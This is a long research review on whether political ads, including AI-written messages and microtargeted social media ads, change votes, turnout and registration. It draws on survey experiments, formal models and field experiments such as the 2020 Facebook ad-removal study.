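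Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, got a similar result with GPT-4 on immigration and school education. Their messages moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points, and tailored messages were not clearly better than generic ones. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more. The 70 percent advantage that Tappin and colleagues found would add 1.75 points to an effect of 2.5 points, so the experiment could have missed an advantage that large.

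Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data in the 2016 US campaign, became notorious for tailoring ads to personality. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of tailoring in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, using the text of real political ads from Facebook in the UK. They recruited people who scored high or low on the personality trait of openness to experience, and used a language model to find ads that matched or did not match them. In three studies with 1,767 participants in total, people rated the matching ads more persuasive. A pop-up warning about the targeting made no meaningful difference.

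This is weaker evidence for microtargeting than it may appear. Participants rated the ads on statements such as "Overall, I like this ad", and nobody measured whether their political opinions had changed. The tailored ads were also compared with badly matched ads rather than with the best generic ad. On NATO, Hackenburg and Margetts would also have found a benefit from tailoring if they had compared only correctly and incorrectly tailored messages (5.62 against 0.96), even though the generic message beat both.

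### How good are AI-written ads?

Language models may write persuasive ads even if they tailor them badly. *LLM-Generated Messages Can Persuade Humans on Policy Issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues) describes three experiments with 4,829 people in total, in which AI-written messages shifted opinions even on polarized policies such as an assault weapons ban. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared messages GPT-4 wrote in the voice of a political party with those of human persuasion experts, using 4,955 participants. GPT-4 matched the experts overall and beat them on some topics, according to a summary in *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025). Telling people that AI wrote a message doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political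 messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which policy messages moved opinion by almost 10 points whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author.

Most of these messages were plain text, but a finished ad involves more than an argument. Higher Ground Labs' *AI and Political Ad Content* describes randomized trials in which AI-assisted campaign material sometimes, but not always, performed as well as human work. Higher Ground Labs invests in political technology, so it had little reason to understate how well the material performed.

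Studies conflict on whether people prefer AI-made commercial ads to human-made ones. Meguellati and colleagues found that people preferred the AI-made ads by 59 to 41 percent when the ads used general appeals such as authority or scarcity, but were evenly split when the ads matched their personality. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* that consumers more often preferred the human-made ads. Neither result is much evidence about political ads because, as Bai and colleagues point out, people can come to like a message more without changing their attitudes.

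Campaigns have adopted AI-generated content without waiting for evidence of its effect on voters. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) covers 12,977 US campaigns and finds that their use of it rose significantly between 2023 and 2025, though they rarely disclosed it. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, counted more than 200 AI-made commercials by late October 2026. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the ads did not change voters' minds. James Talarico, one of the candidates whom opponents most often imitated in deepfakes (realistic AI-made videos of real people), won his Senate race in Texas, but his win is poor evidence of whether deepfakes sway voters because nobody knows what his margin would have been without them.

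AI may help campaigns more by lowering the cost of testing than by improving any single ad. In the simulation by Hewitt and colleagues, each ad costs $15,000 to make, which limits how many a campaign can compare. If true effects follow a bell curve with the spread they measured, the best of five ads will on average be about 59 percent better than a typical ad, and the best of twenty about 95 percent better. A campaign that could make ads almost for free could gain a lot by making and testing many of them. These figures assume a perfect test and AI-made ads that differ from each other as much as human-made ones do, whereas twenty versions of the same script would differ much less.

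### Chatbots are a different product

Some of the most striking results on AI persuasion come from conversations, which a campaign can't simply buy the way it buys space in a feed. In one survey reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video in favour of lower college fees for illegal immigrants, and others discussed the policy with one of four chatbots. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the conversation by 20.3.

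The chatbots were about one and a half times as persuasive as the video, but both were tested on people who had to engage with the message. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, most of the chatbot's effect disappeared when people could talk about whatever they liked. Even in a survey, a conversation isn't always more persuasive than a single message. Argyle and colleagues found that GPT-4 persuaded people about as well with one message as with a six-turn exchange.

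The video's effect of 13.5 points is also far larger than the average presidential ad's 0.85. Chen and colleagues counted any move from neutral or opposed to support, and people probably had firmer views of Donald Trump and Joe Biden than of college fees for immigrants. An effect measured on a policy question is therefore a poor guide to how many votes a candidate's ad will gain.

### How private messages could win an election

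All these experiments test whether a tailored message persuades its reader better than a generic one. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2025) shows mathematically that targeting could also decide an election by sending different messages to groups with opposite wishes.

In the model, a challenger runs against the status quo. The challenger's policy is a number *x* between −1 and 1, the status quo is 0, and voters initially consider every value of *x* equally likely. Left-wing voters would like a policy of −0.2 and right-wing voters one of 0.4, and the challenger needs both groups to win. Voters' dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the policy and their ideal, *v*. It follows that a voter supports the challenger if

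2*v* × (expected value of *x*) ≥ (expected value of *x*²)

The right-hand side can't be negative, so left-wing voters, whose *v* is negative, have to expect a negative *x*, and right-wing voters have to expect a positive one. A public message gives everyone the same information and so the same expectation, which can't be both negative and positive. The challenger therefore has no chance of winning with public ads.

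With private ads, the challenger can tell each group a different range that contains the true policy. The messages are vague but never false.

| | Left-wing voters (*v* = −0.2) | Right-wing voters (*v* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Private message | *x* is between −0.4 and 0.2 | *x* is between −0.4 and 0.8 |
| Expected value of *x* | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2*v* × expected value of *x* | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Expected value of *x*² | 0.04 | 0.16 |

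Both groups are barely willing to vote for the challenger. The challenger can truthfully send both messages whenever *x* lies between −0.4 and 0.2, which is 30 percent of the possible range, so the chance of winning rises from 0 to 30 percent. Greater polarization increases that chance. It rises to about 34 percent if the right-wing voters' ideal moves from 0.4 to 0.5.

Titova's result requires facts that voters can verify, because under the model's assumptions mere promises would not swing such an election. It also requires that the groups don't see each other's ads, so Titova recommends publishing all the ads.

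The experiments on tailoring don't refute this argument, since a private message in the model needn't be more persuasive than a generic one, but they do cast doubt on the size of the effect it predicts. In the model, one message wins over an entire group, whereas the average ad in the Swayable archive moved vote choice by one or two points. Secrecy also helps only if an ad for one group puts off the other. Hackenburg and Margetts found little sign of that, as even wrongly tailored messages moved people in the intended direction by an average of 3 points. But those messages argued for a policy and did not reveal unwelcome facts about a candidate. A proper test would show opposing groups different true facts about the same candidate and then let each group see the other's ad.

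### Why a campaign might target its opponent's supporters

*Political Influence Through Microtargeting* (Eldar and Hidir, 2025) assumes instead that political content makes people think about what they themselves want. In its example, candidate A has a policy of 0, candidate B has a policy of 1, and a voter called Lucy believes her ideal policy is around 0.2. She is 0.2 away from A and 0.8 away from B, so she prefers A by 0.6. She votes only if this preference outweighs the drawbacks of voting, such as the time it takes, and there is a 73 percent chance that it does.

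Suppose an ad makes Lucy reconsider. There is an 80 percent chance that it confirms her leaning and raises her probability of voting for A to about 80 percent, and a 20 percent chance that it gives her doubts and lowers the probability to about 40 percent. On average, she now votes for A with a probability of 72 percent (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40), about a point less than before, so A would have done better not to show her the ad. Ryan leans towards B just as strongly, and such an ad makes him about a point less likely to vote for B, so A should show it to him.

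Whether a campaign should target its own supporters or its opponent's depends on how the effort of voting varies between people. In the estimates Eldar and Hidir use, low effort is the most common. Most people with a clear preference then vote anyway, so confirming that preference adds few votes, while raising doubts keeps more people at home. The campaign should therefore target its opponent's supporters. If high effort were more common, it should target its own.

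Real campaigns mostly advertise to their supporters instead, but often to raise money. When their ads did reach opponents in 2020, the most common goal was persuasion, which fits the theory better. Reaching opponents costs more, but that need not change the advice either, because in Lucy's case an ad shown to a supporter loses votes no matter how little it costs.

The Swayable experiments fit the theory less well. Hewitt and colleagues found broadly similar effects among each party's supporters and somewhat larger effects among independents, whereas the theory implies that a campaign's ads should slightly weaken support on its own side. This is probably because real ads argue for a conclusion, while in the model an ad only prompts reflection and the voter's own nature determines the result.

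Turnout is central to the theory, but the evidence on it is mixed. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) supports the view that targeted messages can keep people from voting, and it argues that studies which report only averages can miss effects on particular groups. But those messages were designed to discourage voting, which is a stronger treatment than a prompt to reflect. Eldar and Hidir cite one study in which microtargeted ads influenced turnout and another that found no significant effect. Allcott and colleagues also found no significant effect, although an average over all users could hide a small loss among one party's supporters and a small gain among the other's.

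## What do field experiments on whole campaigns find?

Field experiments measure the effect of a real campaign, which shows each person dozens or hundreds of ads over weeks or months, mixed in with everything else in the feed. Researchers choose at random which people or places get the ads, and later compare how the groups voted or what they told a pollster. A survey experiment, by contrast, measures the effect of one ad on someone who has agreed to watch it.

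### Removing the ads before the 2020 election

Most field experiments add ads to people's feeds, but Allcott and colleagues removed political ads, which let them study all political advertising on a platform at once. In late summer 2020, Meta placed survey invitations in the feeds of 14.6 million Facebook users and 4.6 million Instagram users. The final samples were 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram.

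From 24 September to 3 November, Meta replaced all political ads with non-political ones in the feeds of a randomly chosen group on each platform. On Facebook, it removed only list-targeted ads from the feeds of a further group. People in that group still saw about 10 political ads a week, compared with 23 in the control group, but hardly any presidential ones (0.55 a week, compared with 4.7). Participants knew that their feeds might change, but not that the study was about ads.

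The researchers had chosen nine main outcomes in advance:

| Outcome | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Answers to factual questions about the election, news and false rumours |
| Affective polarization | How much more people like their own party than the other one |
| Issue polarization | How closely people's views on eight issues match their party's |
| Perceived legitimacy | Belief that elections are free and fair |
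| Participation | Self-reported activities such as protesting, donating or discussing politics |
| Engagement | Likes, comments, clicks and similar actions on political content |
| Trump favourability | Approval of Trump, and warmth towards him compared with Biden |
| Turnout | Whether the person reported voting |
| Trump vote | 1 for a Trump vote, −1 for a Biden vote, 0 for anything else |

With nine outcomes and three treatments, there were 27 comparisons. None was statistically significant once the researchers had allowed for the number of tests.

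For the first five outcomes, the 95 percent confidence intervals (the ranges of effects that fit the data reasonably well) exclude increases of more than 0.043 standard deviations from removing the ads, but include slightly larger decreases. For comparison, college graduates scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on knowledge than other participants, and affective polarization in the US has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. Six weeks without political ads therefore raised polarization by no more than about two years of the long-term trend, and perhaps not at all.

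Undecided voters did not respond detectably differently from other people. Among the people likely to see the most political ads, only engagement changed significantly. These results are good evidence that political ads on social media did not greatly polarize Americans or destroy their trust in the 2020 election.

### The result for list-targeted ads

Two of the 27 comparisons would have counted as significant on their own. Removing all political ads from Facebook was associated with a tiny rise in engagement, of 0.02 standard deviations. The other result looks more important. Among people who lost only list-targeted ads, the margin between the candidates shifted 2.7 percentage points toward Trump. Taken at face value, this means list-targeted ads had been helping Biden.

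The p-value was 0.0069, so a gap at least this large would arise by luck in about 1 in 145 tests of an ad with no effect. But the researchers ran 27 tests. If these were independent, the chance of at least one p-value this low by luck would be about 17 percent.

Allcott and colleagues give three more reasons for doubt. First, removing all Facebook ads, including the list-targeted ones, had no detectable effect on the Trump vote. This reason is especially strong because about 90 percent of presidential ads were list-targeted under the narrow definition, so the few remaining ads would have had to cancel out nearly all of the effect. Second, the apparent effect came mainly from people likely to see few political ads, who should have been affected least. Third, Trump's favourability didn't change, and neither did people's party feelings, issue positions or votes in state-level races.

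### The turnout figures are in the wrong units

The article gives its turnout effects in "percentage points", but its arithmetic treats them as proportions, so the effects are a hundred times larger than stated. For example, it says the confidence intervals rule out turnout effects greater than 0.0069 percentage points. The researchers had designed the Facebook sample to detect a change of 1.5 points, so it could not have been precise enough to rule out one that small.

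The calculation of returns on spending confirms the slip. The upper limit for turnout is about 0.009 per dollar, which the article converts to at most 8.7 additional voters per $1,000. That conversion is correct if 0.009 is a proportion, but if it were in percentage points, $1,000 would bring at most 0.09 voters. The Cato Institute brief also gives 8.7.

With the units corrected, the estimated effect of seeing the ads on turnout, based on official voting records, is −0.9 percentage points, with an interval from −3.2 to +1.3. The result is still null, but much less precise than the labels suggest. The experiment doesn't rule out a one-point effect in either direction, which could matter in a close race.

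### Votes per dollar

The experiment removed both parties' ads, so it did not directly test one party's spending. But people mostly saw ads for their own side. For a Democrat, losing all political ads was therefore similar to losing the Democratic ones, and likewise for a Republican. The researchers used this to estimate the return on spending:

net votes per dollar = effect of the ads per person ÷ extra spending on that person's own side

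The extra spending is the price of the ads a person saw for their own party minus the price of those they saw for the other party. It averaged $1.39 per person over the six weeks, and the ads gained an estimated 0.020 net votes per person, or about 14 net votes per $1,000.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net votes gained per person | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| Extra spending per person | $1.86 | $0.67 | $1.39 |
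| Net votes per $1,000 | 12 | 19 | 14 |
| 95% interval | −2 to 26 | −31 to 69 | −1 to 30 |

Winning over someone who would have voted for the other side counts as two net votes, so 14 net votes could mean seven people who switched or 14 who would otherwise have stayed at home. The television figure of about 6 votes per $1,000 comes from Spenkuch and Toniatti's estimate of $170 per vote. That figure lies well inside the Facebook interval from −1 to 30, so these results don't show that Facebook ads are more than twice as good as television.

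The upper limit of 30 also depends on which ads count as presidential. These figures use the broad definition. Under the narrow one, the same gain in votes corresponds to only $0.54 of spending per person, so the estimate rises to 37 net votes per $1,000, with an interval from −3 to 77. Both versions assume that an ad for the other side does as much harm as an ad for one's own side does good, and that all other political ads have no effect. If ads for a person's own party have the larger effect, the true return is closer to zero.

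The estimate of 0.020 is equivalent to one person in a hundred switching sides after seeing 55 more ads for one party than for the other. In the Swayable surveys, the average presidential ad won over about one person in 120 after a single viewing. So if the estimate is right, around 55 impressions in the feed had about the same effect as one attentive viewing in a survey, which is a smaller gap than the hundredfold one calculated from television's return.

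### Why ads can pay without a detectable effect

Suppose that Facebook ads gained 6 net votes per $1,000, the same as television ads. Spending $1.39 on one person would then gain 0.008 net votes, or one for every 120 people. The experiment's estimate has a standard error of 0.011, which is the typical distance by which chance would move it. With that much noise, the experiment would detect an effect of 0.008 only about one time in nine. To detect it four times out of five, the researchers would have needed roughly 14 times as many participants. The lack of a significant effect is therefore weak evidence about whether the $1.39 was well spent.

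The gain could still be large for a whole state. In a state with five million Facebook users, this level of advertising would cost just under $7 million and have the following results:

| Return on spending | Net votes gained |
|---|---|
| Lower limit of the interval | −10,000 |
| Same as television | 42,000 |
| Best estimate | 100,000 |
| Upper limit of the interval | 210,000 |

Many campaigns in close races would pay $7 million for 42,000 net votes. These figures depend on the participants resembling the state's users and on the opponent not buying more ads in response.

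Even if the ads won no votes, donations could make them worth buying. The ads raised an estimated $687 in donations per $1,000 spent, but the interval runs from a decrease of $833 to an increase of $2,208, so they may have paid for themselves. Among Democrats the estimate was $1,610, though that too could be due to chance.

Ads can also benefit each party without changing who wins, because the two sides' gains partly cancel. Democrats made up 60 percent of the partisans in the calculation and Republicans 40 percent. By the table's estimates, Democratic ads gained Biden 0.014 net votes per partisan (0.60 × 0.023) and Republican ads gained Trump 0.005 (0.40 × 0.013). The difference is a net gain for Biden of 0.009, less than half of the 0.020 that the ads gained for each person's own party. If both parties stopped advertising, the result might barely change, but a party that stopped alone could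 lose votes.

The experiment is a limited guide to other elections. Only a small fraction of the people Meta invited took part. The ads ran in the last six weeks of a bitterly contested presidential race, when most people had already made up their minds, and ads may do more earlier or in less prominent races. Removing ads from one person's feed leaves them in the feeds of that person's friends, so the comparison can miss effects that spread from person to person. The results came out in 2026 but describe the ads and delivery systems of 2020.

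### Eight months of ads for two million voters

Pollsters have complained that field experiments test doses far too small to matter. Mark Mellman compared them to studying the health effects of potato chips by giving one group a single chip. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested a much larger dose in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million on ads against Trump and for Biden over the eight months before the 2020 election. It ran 536 different ads on Facebook, Instagram and the ad network Outbrain in Arizona, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Many were news stories that Acronym paid to promote.

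Before the campaign began, Acronym randomly set aside a control group that would get none of its ads. The researchers then used official records to compare turnout among about 1.7 million voters in the treatment group and 288,000 in the control group. All of these voters had "Trump support scores" between 30 and 70 out of 100, which meant a statistical model had placed them in the middle of the political spectrum.

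Facebook could match only about 60 percent of the treatment group to accounts. Matched people received an average of 754 impressions each, at a cost of $4.46 per person, or about $5.90 per thousand impressions. That is less than a quarter of the average price in the ad-removal experiment, which may be partly because Acronym bought much of its advertising months before most other campaigns.

This large dose had no detectable effect on overall turnout. The estimate was −0.06 percentage points, with an interval from −0.30 to +0.17. The effect differed, however, between two groups at opposite ends of the sample:

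| | Change in turnout (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Biden leaners (scores of 30 to 40) | +0.4 | 0.2 |
| Trump leaners (scores of 60 to 70) | −0.3 | 0.3 |

These figures are changes in whether people voted, though some press coverage has presented them as changes in vote choice. Aggarwal and colleagues state that they could not assess vote choice, because public records show who voted but not for whom. To explain the pattern, they suggest that the ads may have made some Trump leaners think so badly of him that they stayed at home, or may have changed people's enthusiasm without changing their opinion of either candidate.

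Even the 0.7-point difference between the two groups is fairly weak evidence, with a p-value of 0.036, and the fall among Trump leaners, taken alone, could easily be due to chance. The researchers had planned to compare registered Democrats with registered Republicans, but party registration was missing for 72 percent of the sample. They switched to the support scores after seeing data on early voting, though before seeing final turnout. The difference was 1.0 point for early voting and 0.3 points in the opposite direction for voting in person, so the ads may have affected when some people voted as well as whether they did.

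If this campaign changed only turnout, it was poor value for money. Only 60 percent of the treatment group could see the ads, so an average gain of 0.4 points among Biden leaners implies a gain of about 0.7 points among those Acronym reached. At $4.46 per person reached, that is 1.5 extra voters per $1,000, even in this most favourable group. To match television's 6 votes per $1,000, Acronym would also have needed to change people's choice of candidate.

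Acronym's ads may have shifted opinion. According to the analysis plan in the supplement to *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, the advertiser's own surveys found that the ads lowered approval of Trump and improved Biden's position in the race. The plan doesn't give the size of these effects.

The control group could still see political ads from other advertisers. Acronym accounted for only about 1 percent of Facebook spending on presidential ads in its target states, according to the supplement. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding one large advertiser's ads to everyone else's, whereas Allcott and colleagues measured the effect of all political ads together. The sample included nobody over 55 because Acronym had lost its full list of the treatment group and the researchers had to use a surviving part of it.

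*Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* corrects five mistakes in the article and its supplement, none of which affects the conclusions. One sentence gave the audience as "1,993,216 million" people instead of 1,993,216. Another listed July instead of February as the month when Acronym spent the most on persuasion.

### Smaller experiments on vote choice

Votes are secret, so researchers studying vote choice can either survey people or randomly choose whole areas to receive the ads and compare the official results. Surveys about how people voted or plan to vote risk dishonest answers and leave out people who don't respond. Comparing official results measures real votes and captures some of the spillover between neighbours, but there are far fewer areas than voters, and areas differ greatly even before the ads run.

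In *Does Digital Advertising Affect Vote Choice?* (2022), Coppock, Green and Porter used the second method in Florida. Before the 2018 midterms, they randomly assigned 210 ZIP codes to receive one of two video ads or neither. The ads, from a Democratic-leaning group, attacked Republicans over gun control without naming a candidate. They cost $60,000 to run and received 1.1 million views of at least three seconds, but only about 118,000 of those views lasted to the end.

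In the raw results, Democrats did about 0.2 points better in the areas with ads, with a standard error of more than 2 points. After the researchers adjusted for how the same precincts had voted in earlier elections, the difference was −0.04 points, with a standard error of 0.85. The ads could still have moved the result by more than a point in either direction. On its own, an experiment of this size would detect a true effect of one point only 21 percent of the time.

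Anselm Hager used a similar method in *Do Online Ads Influence Vote Choice?* (2019). Before the 2016 Berlin state election, each of 189 postal districts received either emotional ads for the Christian Democrats, factual ads for the party, or no ads. Coppock and colleagues report an estimated gain of 0.9 points for the party, with a standard error of 0.6. Factual ads may have done slightly better than emotional ones.

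Two earlier American experiments relied on surveys. In *Do Online Advertisements Increase Political Candidates' Name Recognition or Favorability?* (2014), David Broockman and Donald Green tested Facebook ads for state legislative candidates and found no clear effect on voters' attitudes. However, the share of voters who remembered the ads was 5.3 percentage points higher among those assigned to receive them than in the control group, according to a summary by the research centre J-PAL. Turitto and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned municipalities to receive digital ads before a Republican primary in Texas.

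The table compares these experiments. The effects in points come from Coppock and colleagues, except the 2020 figure, which is half the change in the margin that Allcott and colleagues found, to match the other rows. The last column is also from Allcott and colleagues. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Experiment | Unit of randomisation | Effect in points | Net votes per 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
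| Allcott and colleagues, US 2020 | Facebook users | 1.0 (0.6) | 0.35 (0.20) |
| Broockman and Green, US 2012 | Voters | 1.6 (1.4) | 0.89 (0.78) |
| Turitto and colleagues, Texas 2014 | Municipalities | 1.1 (2.1) | 0.70 (1.28) |
| Hager, Berlin 2016 | Postal districts | 0.9 (0.6) | 0.92 (0.66) |
| Coppock and colleagues, Florida 2018 | ZIP codes | −0.04 (0.85) | −0.38 (7.96) |

The Florida experiment looks fairly precise in percentage points but very imprecise per ad view. It bought fewer than two views for each voter in the target areas, so even a small error in the vote share is a large error per view. To measure an ad's value for money, an experiment needs many views per voter as well as a large sample.

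None of the five estimates is statistically significant, but four are positive. Weighting each by its precision gives a combined effect of about 0.43 net votes per 1,000 impressions, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.80. At the 2020 price, this is about 17 net votes per $1,000, with an interval from 3 to 32. Together, the experiments suggest that the ads gained votes, though few per person. The calculation assumes that an impression had the same effect in every campaign, and the 2020 experiment has 84 percent of the weight. If researchers were less likely to write up disappointing trials, the combined figure is too high. Adding a Mexican experiment on ads about local governments' records would hardly change the combined figure, because that experiment's estimate (23 votes per 1,000 impressions) is large but very uncertain.

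Coppock and colleagues also combined results, but in percentage points per campaign. They found an average effect of 0.7 points across their own experiment and the three earlier ones. They note that if ads had this effect on the 823,000 voters in their target areas, each net vote would cost $8.68, including the cost of making the ads. That is 115 net votes per $1,000, far too many to be consistent with the ad-removal experiment.

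This price is almost certainly too low. The calculation applies the average effect of several campaigns to the low cost of the Florida campaign, which showed no sign of having that effect. A shift of 0.7 points would mean that about 5,800 people changed sides. If only people who watched the whole ad could change their minds, one in 20 of them would have had to do so, compared with about one viewer in 44 for the average ad in the 2018 Swayable surveys.

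### Getting people to register

Registering to vote should be easier to influence than choosing a candidate. In Britain it takes about five minutes online, and an ad can link straight to the form. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (Unan, John and colleagues, 2023) reports three trials aimed at groups with low registration, such as young people, ethnic minorities and private tenants.

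| Trial | Unit of randomisation | Effect on registration (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 general election | 879 postcode sectors | −0.9 |
| 2021 local elections | 1,981 postcode sectors | −2.0 |
| 2021 local elections | 9,290 supporters of a housing group | +0.1 |

The 2019 ads came from a civic organisation that tried to make young people aware of the vote. The 2021 ads presented registration as easy, encouraged people to complete it or mentioned what others were doing. Neither approach had a detectable effect. The second trial provides the weakest evidence, because the researchers could count only people who had also applied to vote by post.

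Clicks were a misleading measure of success. The 2019 campaign spent about £8,000 and got 18,421 clicks on ads that linked to the government's registration page. Unan and colleagues report that gains above 2.3 points fall outside the confidence intervals of all three trials. Roughly 400,000 young people lived in the areas that the 2019 ads reached, so the campaign can't have added more than about 9,000 registrations, or one for every two clicks, and it may well have added none. Perhaps many of those who clicked had already registered, would have registered anyway or never finished the form.

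But the true effect could be below the 2.3-point limit and still matter. Unan and colleagues estimate that door-to-door canvassing raises registration by about 2.2 points, so the trials don't rule out that ads work as well as canvassing. Even a gain of 0.1 points in 2019 would have meant about 400 extra registrations at £20 each, and detecting it would take a far larger trial.

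## Under what conditions does paid content shift opinion more?

The largest experiments on social media ads took place where persuasion is probably hardest. The 2020 US presidential race had two famous candidates, clear party labels and constant news coverage. Six weeks of Facebook ads had no detectable effect on the vote. Ads might shift opinion more if they contain new information, if voters hardly know the candidates, or if party labels give little guidance. Advertising early, reaching most of a community at once, or using a messenger people trust might also help.

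The most reliable way to test whether a condition matters is to vary it at random within one experiment. Researchers have done this for the share of a community that ads reach and, less cleanly, for the messenger. To test timing, they have repeated the same message early and late in a campaign. The evidence on new information, little-known candidates and party labels comes mostly from comparing elections or audiences that also differ in other ways.

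### New information

Before Mexico's local elections of 1 July 2018, the non-partisan group Borde Político ran Facebook video ads about how mayors had spent federal money meant for infrastructure in poor areas. Each 26-second ad gave the share of the money that federal auditors had found misspent or unaccounted for. Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues (2024), in *Mass Political Information on Social Media*, used this campaign as an experiment in 128 municipalities. Most voters knew little about the audits, and the news was often good, since the auditors had found no irregular spending in 61 of the municipalities.

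The ads ran for a week and appeared 7.3 million times in the feeds of 2.7 million people. They cost $17,423, or about $2.40 per thousand impressions, a tenth of the US price in 2020. About 15 percent of adults in the targeted areas watched at least three seconds.

In those areas, the mayor's party gained an average of 2.6 percentage points compared with municipalities that had no ads (p = 0.10). Where the news was good, with irregular spending below the median of less than 1 percent, the party gained 6.1 points (standard error 2.3). Where the news was bad, with irregular spending above the median, the party lost 2.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

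The difference in effect by audit result is weaker evidence than the average effect, because the experiment did not randomize audit results. Enríquez and colleagues had planned this comparison but did not set the cutoff in advance. The gain for clean mayors persisted when they adjusted for 11 other characteristics of the municipalities. But no group saw a similar ad without new information, so the experiment can't show that novelty made the difference. Voters may also have believed the ads because the sponsor was not a party.

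Allcott and colleagues convert the Mexican result to 23 votes per 1,000 impressions, compared with 0.35 in their own experiment. The standard error is 14, so the 95 percent interval runs from about −5 to 51, and the gap between the two experiments could be due to chance. At the Mexican price, that rate would mean about ten cents per vote, which is hard to believe if the ads influenced only the people who saw them.

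### Reaching most of a community

Enríquez and colleagues designed the Mexican experiment to test whether the ads also influenced people who weren't targeted. They divided each municipality into areas of similar population, then randomly assigned the municipality to have ads in none, one-fifth or four-fifths of its areas. They also chose which areas got the ads at random. They call the targeted share of the electorate "saturation".

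The table shows the change in vote share for the mayor's party where there was little or no irregular spending, in percentage points compared with municipalities without ads. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Saturation | Targeted areas | Untargeted areas |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 2.2 (2.7) | 0.9 (2.6) |
| 80 percent | 7.9 (2.7) | 7.8 (2.8) |

At high saturation, the party gained as much in areas without ads as in areas with them. People in the targeted areas were no more likely to watch the ads at high saturation than at low, so something else must account for the extra 5.7 points there. Bad news seemed to spread too. Parties with more irregular spending lost about 4 points in targeted areas at high saturation and almost nothing at low saturation, but this difference was no longer significant after adjusting for other characteristics. Because gains from good news and losses from bad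 news offset each other, saturation made no significant difference to the average across all mayors.

Conversation between voters is the most likely explanation for the size of the effect. If the ads had affected only their viewers, they would have had to win over between 35 and 71 percent of the viewers who did not already support the party. The average ad in the 2018 Swayable surveys won over about 2.3 percent of viewers. The effect was also larger in municipalities where residents were more likely to be Facebook friends with each other. Sharing and commenting on Facebook added only 5 to 10 percent to the impressions, so most of the conversation probably happened offline.

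A search for other explanations found only four responses to the ads from candidates and no newspaper articles about them. Facebook may have shown some ads to people who lived outside the targeted areas, but this would explain the results only if at least two-thirds of the ads had been misdirected.

Even so, each figure for clean mayors comes from only about 20 municipalities. In 5,000 simulated repetitions of the random assignment, chance alone produced a larger saturation difference than the one observed 6.2 percent of the time in targeted areas and 2.9 percent of the time in untargeted areas.

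Saturation may not be enough on its own. The gun-control ads that Coppock and colleagues tested in Florida also covered whole neighbourhoods, with more views per voter than in Mexico, but had no detectable effect. Most Americans had already heard both sides of that issue, and people may pass an ad's message on to others only if it gives them something to talk about.

### Little-known candidates and weak party labels

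In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier US field experiments with nine of their own. Most of the 49 tested letters, phone calls or visits, and only a few tested online ads. The table gives the average effects on vote choice from the 40 earlier experiments.

| Type of contest | Average effect (points) | 95% interval |
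|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| Party primary | 4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |
| Ballot measure | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |

Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that contact late in a general election persuades one voter in 800. They argue that by then voters have heard the arguments they care about, and that the party label tells most people which candidate to choose. The label doesn't help voters choose in a primary, where all the candidates belong to the same party, or on a ballot measure, which has no party label. Kalla and Broockman describe the effects in both as clear, but the interval for primaries includes zero. That interval is based on seven estimates, which range from 0.4 to 42 points.

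One of their own experiments compares races among the same voters. In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers talked to people about the presidential and Senate races and left leaflets about the races for governor and state supreme court. The conversations had no detectable effect. The leaflets raised support for the supreme court candidate, whose race had no party labels, by roughly 9 points. Support for the candidate for governor rose by about 4 points, which could be due to chance.

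This pattern fits the theory, but the gap between the two leaflet results could be due to chance. Voters tend to know less about judges than about governors, so the gap could also come from unfamiliar candidates rather than the missing party label. Some people may have had the leaflets in front of them when they answered the survey.

There is even less evidence on little-known candidates for ads in feeds. The small experiments on state legislative candidates and a Texas primary produced higher estimates of the effect per impression than the 2020 presidential experiment, but these estimates were very imprecise. The 2020 Swayable ads had slightly larger effects for lower offices than for the presidency. None of these comparisons varied how well voters knew the candidate.

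New information can sometimes change votes even when voters know the candidates' parties. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, a group that supported abortion rights surveyed voters and wrote only to those who agreed with it. Many of them did not know that the Republican senator did not consistently share their view. The letters corrected this and shifted the vote by 3.9 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 6.6. Kalla and Broockman think few campaigns could copy this, because most voters don't answer surveys and few candidates disagree so much with their voters.

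### Early ads and how quickly their effects fade

Campaigns can also advertise before voters have heard from the other side. Kalla and Broockman found four cases in which researchers measured the effect of early contact immediately and then again closer to the election. In three of them, researchers also tested the same kind of message late in the campaign. Effects are in percentage points.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured immediately | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
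|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television ads, Texas governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio senator | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not tested |

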